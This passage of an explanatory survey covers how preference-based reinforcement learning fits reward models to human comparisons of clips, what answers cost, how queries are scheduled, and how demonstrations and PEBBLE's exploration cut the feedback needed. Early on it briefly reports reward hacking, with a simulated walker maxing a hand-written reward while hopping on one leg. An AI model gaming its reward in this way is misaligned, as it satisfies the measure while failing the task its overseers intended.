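# Feedback efficiency in learning reward functions from human preferences: choosing queries, preparing the policy and exploring

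## How an agent learns a reward function from comparisons of clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from a person's judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. A program shows the person pairs of short video clips, fits a reward function to the answers, and trains the agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. The approach suits tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot easily describe in code. Its main drawback is how much of the person's time it takes. Each answer carries at most about one bit of information, and a training run can take hundreds or thousands of answers, so many researchers have looked for ways to train a capable agent with fewer.

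In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the state is the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action is how hard to turn each joint. The policy, usually a neural network, maps states to actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment then returns a number, the reward, computed by a function that someone has to write. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time.

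### Why people compare clips

Writing a reward function by hand is difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that success is hard to define formally in many tasks. A reward for success alone may also come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, and agents find ways to collect these without doing the task. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker trained on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When 200 human answers replaced the written reward, it walked on both. Writing a reward function can also take longer than teaching one through comparisons. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip and got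 a clumsier flip than the one they taught with about 900 comparisons in under an hour.

A person could instead demonstrate the task, but few people can steer a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. To compare clips, a person only has to make a relative judgement, not choose the right action at every moment. *PrefO2O* (2026) still gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons.

The case against numerical scores is weaker than its popularity suggests. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, whose method most later work builds on, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they reported this from experience and did not measure it. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe the advantage as an assumption. In their simulations,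 six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, produced broadly competitive agents, but the ratings came from a program, which does not tire or change its standards as a person might.

Christiano and colleagues ran one direct test of the two formats, also with a program answering. On simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to exact reward totals, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari video games, where the experimenters had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither format was consistently better. Comparisons therefore have an advantage when rewards vary in scale, whether or not people find them easier. However, each comparison contains little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that this leaves a reward model prone to attributing reward to the wrong feature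 of the behaviour.

A clip, also called a segment, is a short sequence of an agent's observations and actions, usually lasting one to two seconds. Single frames give a viewer too little context. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Raters needed a fixed amount of time to understand very short clips, but beyond a certain length, viewing time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true.

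### The training loop

A query is a request to say which of two clips is better, and the teacher is whoever answers it. The teacher may be a person or a scripted teacher, a program that answers using a known reward function hidden from the agent. The loop of Christiano and colleagues works as follows.

1. The policy, which at first moves at random, acts in the environment and leaves a record of states and actions.
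2. A program cuts clips from the record and pairs them. It draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as the teacher will see and keeps those on which several versions of the reward model disagree most.
3. The teacher watches a pair and gives one of four answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are equally good, or they cannot be compared.
4. The program refits the reward model, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number, to the answers collected so far.
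5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's predictions. These exist for every step, including the great majority that no teacher has seen. The altered policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

The parts run at the same time, so the agent does not have to wait for a person to answer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reproduces the instructions given to the paid raters, which were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This rule matters because the mathematics below assumes that an answer depends only on what happens inside the two clips.

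Asking every question at the start would be simpler, but it works badly because a random policy visits only a small part of the environment. As the policy improves, its visitation distribution (how often it reaches each state and action) shifts to places that the early answers didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. In the full method, raters judged a quarter of the robotics comparisons on the untrained policy's behaviour. The program then asked for comparisons less often as training went on, and by two million frames the rate had fallen to half its starting value.

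On eight simulated robotics tasks, the agent trained with 700 human answers per task did nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Each of these results comes from a single run, while the curves for the scripted teacher average five runs. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each. The agent matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level.

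The loop is still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) keeps the same alternation but uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, as the teacher. It also points out why queries must be chosen, since a store of N clips contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, and 1,000 clips therefore give 499,500 possible questions. Some recent methods, such as *SP3O* (2026), drop the reward model and update the policy directly from estimated differences between clips.

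### From an answer to a reward

The reward model needs numbers and the teacher supplies only choices. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that the chance of preferring a clip grows with its summed reward relative to the other clip's. Write $R_1$ for the sum of predicted rewards $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ over the steps of clip 1, and $R_2$ for the same sum over clip 2. Then

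$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model assigns clip 1 a sum of 2 and clip 2 a sum of 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the predicted chance that the teacher prefers clip 1 is 7.39/10.11, or about 0.73. To fit the model, the program compares this prediction with the actual answer through the cross-entropy loss,

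$$L = -\left[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\right],$$

where the label $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ encodes the answer. Training lowers the total loss over all stored answers. For this pair the four possible answers have these effects:

| Teacher's answer | Label | Loss | Effect on the gap $R_1-R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | (1, 0) | 0.31 | widens it, with force 0.27 |
| Clip 2 is better | (0, 1) | 1.31 | narrows it, with force 0.73 |
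| Equally good | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.81 | narrows it, with force 0.23 |
| Cannot compare | none | none | none; the program discards the pair |

The force in the last column is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, which equals the difference between $P(1 \succ 2)$ and $\mu_1$. An answer therefore changes the model more when it is further from the predicted probability. Most schemes for choosing queries start from some version of this fact.

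With this formula alone, a few mistaken answers could distort the fit. If the gap were 10 and the teacher pressed the wrong key, the loss would be about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher answers at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice. The predicted probability then stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on any single answer is at most about 3.

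The answers do not fully determine the zero point of the learned reward or how reward is divided among the steps of a clip. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises both sums equally and changes no prediction, so the program rescales the rewards to a standard range before the policy trains on them. A clip of 25 steps with a sum of 2 might earn 0.08 at each step or all of it at one step, and an answer about that clip fits both equally well. Only other clips that share some of the same states can narrow down the possibilities. The reward function is therefore learned from whole clips, but the policy trains on its values at individual steps. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch makes it much harder to determine which actions earned the reward. Their method also uses scores for whole clips when updating the policy, and it outperforms earlier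 methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion.

### Ensembles

With few answers, many different reward functions fit the data about equally well. An ensemble of reward models that start from different random weights gives some indication of which parts of the output are guesswork, which a single network does not. Christiano and colleagues use three models and train each on its own sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. For each model, they hold out about 37 per cent of the data to check for overfitting. The policy's reward is the average of the models' normalised outputs.

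The spread of the ensemble members' predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose three models give clip 1 a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning in one pair, and a 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 chance in another. Both averages are 0.5. All three predictions for the second pair are close to a tie, but those for the first conflict, so an answer would show that at least one model is wrong. Disagreement sampling selects the pairs with the widest spread. Three models give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, and Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation to the value of an answer.

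### Why a changing reward model unsettles the policy

Reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward function is fixed. Here it changes each time the program refits it, and how much harm this does depends on which experience the algorithm learns from. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns only from data the current policy has just collected, then discards it. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), keeps past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly, so it usually needs far fewer steps in the environment.

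Rewards stored in the replay buffer become outdated when the reward model is refitted. Each entry in the buffer holds a state, an action, the next state, and the reward that the model predicted at the time. Suppose an early reward model gives a walking robot 0.9 for leaning forward, and after 200 more answers the refitted model gives it 0.1, because leaning tends to end in a fall. The buffer now contains both rewards for similar behaviour. The critic, which estimates future return, learns a blend of the two, and the policy follows a goal that matches neither model. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms. Lee and colleagues kept the replay buffer in PEBBLE and recomputed its stored rewards after every refit.

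On-policy learning has a milder form of the same difficulty. A policy that has settled on one way of moving seldom tries others, so it may not adapt when the reward changes. For the robotics tasks, the only setting of the learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues adjusted was the bonus that keeps the policy's actions partly random. A small revision of the reward can also cause a large change in behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that, for this reason, several methods that use preferences to correct a hand-written reward gave oscillating or worsening results as preferences accumulated.

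### Feedback efficiency and sample efficiency

Feedback efficiency is how well the agent performs for a given number of answered queries, while sample efficiency is how well it performs for a given number of steps in the environment. OpenAI used "sample efficiency" in 2017 to mean feedback efficiency. Its agent learned a backflip from about 900 answers, but it also needed about 70 hours of simulated experience. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, measures feedback efficiency by setting several feedback budgets, each the total number of queries the teacher will answer in a run. It compares the agent's return at each budget with the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

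A method can improve sample efficiency or feedback efficiency without improving the other. Suppose a team replaces an on-policy algorithm with an off-policy one, asks the same 1,000 queries, and gets an equally good agent after one million steps instead of ten million. Sample efficiency has risen tenfold, but feedback efficiency has not changed. Now suppose the agent explores without feedback for an extra million steps before the first query, and then needs only 500 answers to reach the same result. Feedback efficiency has doubled in exchange for more environment steps. That tradeoff is often worthwhile in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot.

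In published comparisons the two tend to appear together. With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks, averaged over ten runs. An on-policy version of the older method, given at least as many answers, did worse than its own counterpart trained on the true reward. PEBBLE differs from the older method in its learning algorithm, in how it prepares the policy and in how it picks queries, so the result doesn't separate the effects of these changes. A faster learner can also look better at a fixed number of answers because training stopped before the slower one had made full use of its reward model.

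Three things affect feedback efficiency most directly. The first is the choice of pairs, since the teacher can answer only a tiny fraction of the possible queries. The second is what the policy can do before the first query, because clips of random twitching give the teacher little to judge. The third is where the agent explores during training. An intrinsic reward, which the agent computes without the teacher's answers, can steer it towards states where the reward model is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues found few studies of this approach.

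## What the teacher's answers cost and where they are wasted

A feedback budget depends first on how long a person takes to give each answer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, paid raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips. At that pace, the 700 answers for a simulated robot take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 for an Atari game take about 4.5 to 7.5 hours. Christiano and colleagues report 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time for their experiments, so the Atari raters must have averaged only a little over 3 seconds per answer.

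The same researchers compared the costs of labour and computing. Five thousand answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. They argued that further savings in answers would bring diminishing returns because the two costs were already similar, but newer figures weaken that argument.

### Time and price since 2017

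Later studies mostly recorded slower answers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) allowed for 750 answers an hour. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) timed a person comparing clips of a simulated racing car. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people chose signals for a robot to use. Text takes longer to judge because people have to read it. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot responses, and in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators ranked pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

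| What the person judges | Average time per answer | Answers per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of robots and Atari games | 3–5 s | 720–1,200 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Clips of Atari games | 4.8 s | 750 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Clips of a racing car | 7.1 s | 508 | Kazantzidis and colleagues |
| Signals for a robot | 27 s | 133 | *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* |
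| Chatbot responses | 56–57 s | about 64 | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Pairs of long text answers | 419 s | about 9 | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |

Times also vary widely within a task. For the racing car, the standard deviation was 6.5 seconds, nearly as large as the mean. A trial of 20 answers would therefore give the mean to within about 3 seconds, and a trial of 100 answers to within about 1.3 seconds. Comparing is not always faster than scoring. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took about 10 seconds to rate a caption and were not significantly faster at comparing two, probably because they had twice as much to read.

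Pay has risen as well. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid £9 an hour on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, or about $16 an hour with the site's fee. At 7.1 seconds each, 5,000 answers would take almost ten hours and cost about $158. According to *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a much newer graphics processor than the one used in 2017 rents for $1.75 an hour, or $42 a day. Labour would cost nearly four times as much as computing, compared with about one and a half times in 2017. At the faster 2017 pace, labour would still cost about $80, or about twice as much as computing.

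For language models the gap is far wider. *Balancing the Budget* prices one human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00, while an hour on the same processor was enough to fine-tune a model on 10,000 examples. Annotating those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000, and the computing would cost $1.75. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that industry-wide spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models. They inferred the spending from the revenues of labelling companies, which sell much more than comparisons, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

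A language model can supply preferences for much less money than a person can. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a human preference between two chatbot responses costs $1.30 to $1.55, while one that language models generate and judge costs one to two cents. The human price varies widely between projects, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Banerjee and colleagues found that, at every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic preferences trained a model at least as good as human ones did. Human preferences produced better models only at $13,000, on one of two tasks and for two of three models. However, another language model graded the results, which may have favoured the synthetic preferences.

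Programs cannot yet entirely replace people as teachers for agents that act in an environment. In *Preference VLM* (2025), answers from a vision-language model alone were too noisy for learning a good reward function. After the model was adapted using some human answers, the agents performed as well as earlier ones while needing up to 50 per cent fewer human answers.

A budget should also cover time when the person is not answering. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested an older method that takes over three minutes to compute each new clip by optimisation. Its best result required 102 minutes of labelling and 242 minutes of waiting. In their own method, a person drove a car in a learned simulator for about five minutes, and a program cut all the clips from those drives.

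Pairs that the teacher cannot compare take time too, although the program discards them. If a share $d$ of pairs ends this way and each takes $s$ seconds, then $N$ usable answers take

$$\text{hours} = \frac{N s}{3600\,(1-d)}.$$

If each answer takes 7 seconds and a tenth of the pairs are discarded, collecting a thousand usable answers takes about 2.2 hours. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues allowed 10,000 to 20,000 answers for robotic manipulation tasks. A scripted teacher supplies these instantly, but a person taking 4 seconds per answer would need 11 to 22 hours for a single training run.

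### How much an answer can teach

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the more likely answer had probability $p$, the expected information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A person who takes 4 seconds per answer gives 900 answers an hour. Those answers carry up to 900 bits of information if both options in every pair were equally likely to be preferred, 422 bits if the reward model could already predict each answer with probability 0.9, and only 73 bits if it could do so with probability 0.99.

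Mistakes further reduce the information in each answer. If the teacher presses the wrong key with probability $\varepsilon$, the answer to an evenly balanced pair conveys $1-H(\varepsilon)$ bits about the true preference. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5 to 10 per cent, which leave 0.71 to 0.53 bits per answer. At 750 answers an hour, that is 400 to 535 bits, even if every pair is evenly balanced. This agrees with their estimate of "a few hundred bits per hour".

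An answer also doesn't directly show how much better the preferred clip is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the answer is the same whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if other queries happen to compare clips of intermediate value.

Allowing ties raises the limit to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, and in the racing study it added only 0.3 seconds per answer. When a person's time is limited, the relevant measure is information per second, which the method in *Beyond Labels* (2026) maximises when it picks a query. Once someone has watched two clips, answering another question about them takes little extra time. Kazantzidis and colleagues also asked whether each clip showed unsafe driving, which raised the time per answer from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds. The car trained with these extra answers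 spent significantly less time on the grass.

### Three ways to waste an answer

Many early answers compare incoherent clips from an untrained policy. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues note that such clips differ little and are probably hard to judge. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters gave 175 answers per robot on these clips, a quarter of the robotics total, and another 500 for each Atari game. These answers were still useful, because the policy needs some reward to start learning from. Christiano and colleagues trained the Atari reward model on the early Atari answers before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk that an untrained reward model would push the policy irreversibly into bad habits.

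Other answers are wasted because the choice is obvious or because there is nothing to choose between. If a walking robot falls over in one clip and strides forward in the other, a half-trained reward model can already predict the answer, but the person still has to watch both clips. In other pairs, neither clip may show anything of interest. Points are so rare in the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye that Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of pairs in which the agent scored in neither clip. Sometimes a clip doesn't show what the rater needs to see. The 2017 instructions for a pendulum task warned raters to expect many clips in which the pendulum had swung off the screen.

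A tie can still be a useful answer. Lee and colleagues tested a scripted teacher that declared a tie when two clips had similar rewards, and another that skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, both taught the agent better than a teacher that always named the clip with the higher reward. A forced choice may add detail that the agent does not need. In the driving game Enduro, nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and a scripted teacher always picked the one with the higher score. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model failed to fit many of these answers but learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent still played well.

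The teacher's answers are wasted most when the agent has never done anything good, because a teacher cannot prefer behaviour that appears in no clip. Agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained from comparisons alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with 6,800 answers from a scripted teacher. A person would have needed about nine hours to give that many. On Q\*bert, the agent learned more from 1,100 answers and an expert player's demonstrations than from 6,800 answers alone.

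Teachers can sometimes help by rewarding partial progress, but only if it leads to further progress. In the 2017 experiments on Enduro, random exploration rarely got the agent past another car. Human raters preferred clips in which it came closer to passing one, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score. In games where exploration is harder, Ibarz and colleagues' raters favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but the learned reward then trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

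### Choosing the length of a clip

Longer clips provide more information per clip but less per frame, so the best length depends on how much of the person's time the extra frames take. Christiano and colleagues chose the length at which viewing time starts to grow in proportion to clip length. Lengthening a shorter clip adds information for almost no extra viewing time, but past that point each added second takes a full second to watch and adds less information than the one before.

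In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues compared longer clips with single steps on the four-legged robot, averaging ten runs for each. The longer clips produced a better agent, probably because they gave the reward model more context. The comparison used a scripted teacher and counted only the number of answers, so it ignored any extra viewing time. This probably matters little for short clips, since Christiano and colleagues found that people compared them nearly as fast as single states.

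The racing study did measure how long people took, although it compared different kinds of feedback. People needed 1.7 seconds to label a single state as good, neutral or unsafe, about a quarter of the time they needed to compare two clips. Even so, after 20 minutes of feedback of either kind, agents taught by comparisons scored considerably higher than those taught by labels.

Clips have stayed about the same length since 2017. Human teachers watched one-second clips for PEBBLE and 1.5-second clips for *CLARIFY* (2025). The number of steps in a clip varies more, because simulators differ in how many steps they take per second. In the 2017 robotics tasks, a 1.5-second clip covered 15 to 60 steps. A person's viewing time depends on the seconds, but the reward model has to divide credit among the steps, so both numbers need checking when a method moves to a new environment.

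### Spreading the queries over training

A feedback schedule determines how many queries the teacher answers at each stage of training. In the 2017 method, the query rate fell during training and was roughly proportional to $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $T$ is the step at which the rate has halved. For the Atari games, $T$ was five million. Ibarz and colleagues used the same rule. PEBBLE uses the same number of queries in every session.

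In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested whether the query schedule matters by training PEBBLE with a uniform schedule, a decreasing one that doubled the first batch of queries, and an increasing one that halved it. Each schedule used the same total number of answers from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes, and they averaged the results over ten runs. Neither the decreasing nor the increasing schedule brought a large gain in most environments. This result may not carry over to a method that starts from random behaviour, because PEBBLE prepares its policy before the first query and so its early clips are more varied than those of an untrained policy.

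Extreme schedules do matter, as the failure of asking everything at the start showed. Human teachers can also make a schedule uneven by accident. The 2017 contractors worked irregular hours, and Christiano and colleagues attributed the erratic progress of the one-legged Hopper robot to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. They also suspected that bursts of answers had concentrated the feedback on a narrow range of behaviour in the Atari games. For a small budget, a uniform schedule is a reasonable default, and having the teacher available throughout training matters more than exactly how the query rate changes over time.

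## Preparing the policy before the first query

People can only judge what the agent already does, so their first answers are more informative if it can do something coherent by then. Ibarz and colleagues had the agent imitate an expert before the first query. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues let the agent explore without a teacher and rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar states. More recent methods start from learned skills or from robot policies that can already do the task. Each approach reduces the number of answers needed but requires something else, such as an expert's time or extra steps in the environment.

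### Why a random policy makes poor clips

An untrained policy chooses each action almost independently of the last, so its actions tend to cancel out. Suppose a robot pushes a joint with a random force between −1 and 1 at every step. Over a clip of 50 steps, the average push is typically about 0.08 in either direction. The joint shakes around its starting position, so most clips look much the same.

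People often misjudge which of two similar clips is better. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots and checked the answers against the true rewards. The closer two clips were in true reward, the more often people chose the wrong one.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher's answer carries much less information when the two clips have similar summed rewards. If the sums differ by 2, the teacher prefers the better clip 88 per cent of the time, and the answer carries about 0.47 bits about which clip is better. If they differ by 0.1, the teacher prefers the better clip only 52.5 per cent of the time, and the answer carries about 0.002 bits.

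### Imitating an expert

Ibarz and colleagues used deep Q-learning from demonstrations, an algorithm in which a neural network estimates the return that would follow from each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

1. An expert plays the game several times. The recordings contain three to nine episodes per game.
2. The policy learns to imitate the expert. It incurs a penalty unless it values the expert's action above every other action by a margin of at least 1. If it values the expert's action at 3 and the best alternative at 2.5, the penalty is 0.5.
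3. The imitating policy plays the game. A program cuts 500 random pairs of clips from this play, and the teacher compares them.
4. In some experiments, the program also pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 labels without using any of the teacher's time.
5. The program fits the reward model to all the labels. It then trains the policy on the demonstrations again, because the algorithm also learns from rewards and the reward model's predictions were meaningless the first time.
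6. The usual loop begins. It has 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the teacher compares new pairs from each round.

The demonstrations stay in the replay buffer permanently and the imitation penalty continues to apply, so the expert influences the whole run.

The researchers tested this on nine Atari games, with three runs of 50 million steps for each setting. A scripted teacher gave 6,800 answers on the full schedule and a half, a quarter or a sixth as many on the shorter schedules. The comparison included agents that learned only by imitation and others that learned only from answers. The table gives scores for the full schedule. The demonstration lengths assume play at 15 recorded steps per second, the rate the researchers used to count human time.

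| Game | Expert's average score | Length of demonstrations | Agent's score, answers only | Agent's score, with demonstrations and automatic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 43 min | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 12 min | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 47 min | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 37 min | no gain from extra answers | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 20 min | no progress | 3,000 |
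| Pong | −8 | 20 min | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 12 min | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 84 min | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 64 min | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In the first three, an agent rarely scores points by chance. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference.

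Demonstrations reduce human time by less than they reduce the number of answers needed, because they take time to record. On Q\*bert, demonstrations more than made up for a sixfold cut in answers. At 750 answers an hour, the shortest schedule takes 1.5 hours and the demonstrations take another 1.4, compared with 9.1 hours for the full schedule, so human time fell about threefold. Across the games, Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

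A few demonstrations provided most of the benefit. Using a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using the full set. For Q\*bert, using half would cut demonstration time from 84 minutes to 42.

Answers were still necessary in most games. With both demonstrations and answers, the agent beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games it did so on every schedule. In Private Eye, the answers made the imitating agent much worse unless the program added the automatic pairs, which also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

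The automatic pairs assume that the expert always plays better than the agent. In Breakout, the expert did not use the strong tactic of sending the ball through a gap to bounce behind the wall, and the automatic pairs lowered the agent's score. In Enduro, every trained agent outscored the expert, and the demonstrations hindered the agent. However, a weak expert does not always hurt the agent's performance. The Pong expert lost by 8 points on average, but the agent won by 19 with or without the demonstrations.

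Most of these results come from the scripted teacher. When contractors answered the queries instead, performance was similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalized the agent for dying, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The estimate that demonstrations halve human time may therefore be too optimistic for games like these.

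### Exploring without a teacher

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, and Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid that requirement. In PEBBLE, the agent first spends 10,000 steps trying to visit as wide a range of states as it can. Its intrinsic reward comes from state entropy, which measures how widely the agent's visits are spread:

$$H(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(s)\right],$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. An agent that stays near one state has low entropy. The density itself is unknown, but the distances between visited states give an estimate of it.

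Take $N$ visited states, each a list of $q$ numbers, and let $d_i$ be the distance from state $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $d_i$ around state $i$ contains about $k$ of the $N$ states. Its volume is $c_q d_i^{\,q}$, where $c_q$ depends only on the number of dimensions. The density is roughly the share of states in the ball divided by its volume, so

$$p(s_i) \approx \frac{k}{N c_q d_i^{\,q}}, \qquad -\ln p(s_i) \approx q \ln d_i + \ln\frac{N c_q}{k}.$$

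Averaging over all the states gives

$$\hat H(s) \approx \frac{q}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln d_i + \text{constant}.$$

The constant does not depend on where the agent goes. The agent can therefore raise the estimate by reaching states that are far from their $k$-th neighbours, and PEBBLE rewards each step accordingly:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \ln \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ in the replay buffer. The program also divides this reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady.

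Suppose an agent on a line has visited positions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and $k$ is 2. Before that division, the rewards are:

| Position | Distance to second-nearest neighbour | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.59 |

The isolated position, 2.0, gives the highest reward, so the agent learns to return there. Once the agent has also visited 1.9 and 2.1, the reward at 2.0 falls to −2.30 and the agent has to explore other positions. If $k$ were 1, the visit to 1.9 alone would have had the same effect.

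This preparation is short compared with the rest of training. With a budget of 1,400 answers, PEBBLE collects 140 answers every 20,000 steps on the two-legged robots Walker and Cheetah, and 70 on the four-legged Quadruped. Collecting them all therefore takes roughly 200,000 to 400,000 steps, and the exploration adds 2.5 to 5 per cent to that.

### Relabelling the replay buffer

After the exploration phase, PEBBLE trains the policy with SAC and recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer each time it refits the reward model. The stored states and actions remain valid because they record what happened in the environment. Relabelling therefore takes some computation but no further human answers or environment steps, and it lets each batch of answers change what the agent learns from all its past experience.

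Relabelling also makes the exploratory steps useful for the task. They enter the buffer with novelty rewards, which the first refit replaces with predictions of what the teacher wants. An on-policy algorithm would already have discarded that experience. Three years earlier, Ibarz and colleagues had instead solved the problem of outdated rewards by storing no rewards in the buffer and computing them from the current reward model whenever the program drew a batch.

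### How much the exploration contributes

In the comparison on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped described earlier, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers did as well as SAC. Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with 400 and 700 answers, and gave Preference PPO, their on-policy version of the 2017 method, 1,400 or 2,100.

PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a robot arm, but with far larger budgets. The budget was 2,500 to 10,000 answers for four of the tasks, 25,000 for sweeping an object into a hole and 50,000 for opening a drawer. At 4 seconds each, 25,000 answers would take a person about 28 hours.

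To separate the effects of relabelling and exploration, the researchers added them one at a time on Quadruped, with 1,400 answers and ten runs. Relabelling improved performance significantly. Adding exploration made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final return. They tested only this robot, so the relative size of the two effects may differ on other tasks.

Preference PPO also improved on Quadruped and Walker when given the same exploration, so the benefit does not depend entirely on relabelling. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE and Preference PPO the same exploration and the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, so most of its lead probably comes from off-policy learning with relabelling. None of these experiments shows whether exploration helps by producing better clips or by giving the policy a better start.

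PEBBLE also needed few answers from people. It learned a backflip on Hopper from 50 answers and a front-leg wave on Quadruped from 200, while OpenAI's backflip had taken about 900. PEBBLE's results were demonstrations rather than controlled tests, and the answers came from the researchers themselves, who knew the system well.

The technique is still in use. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* applies the same intrinsic reward before training a simulated drone with preferences. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses no exploratory steps and relies instead on prior knowledge about the reward. Its budgets are 500 answers for Walker and 1,000 for Quadruped.

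### Learning distinct skills

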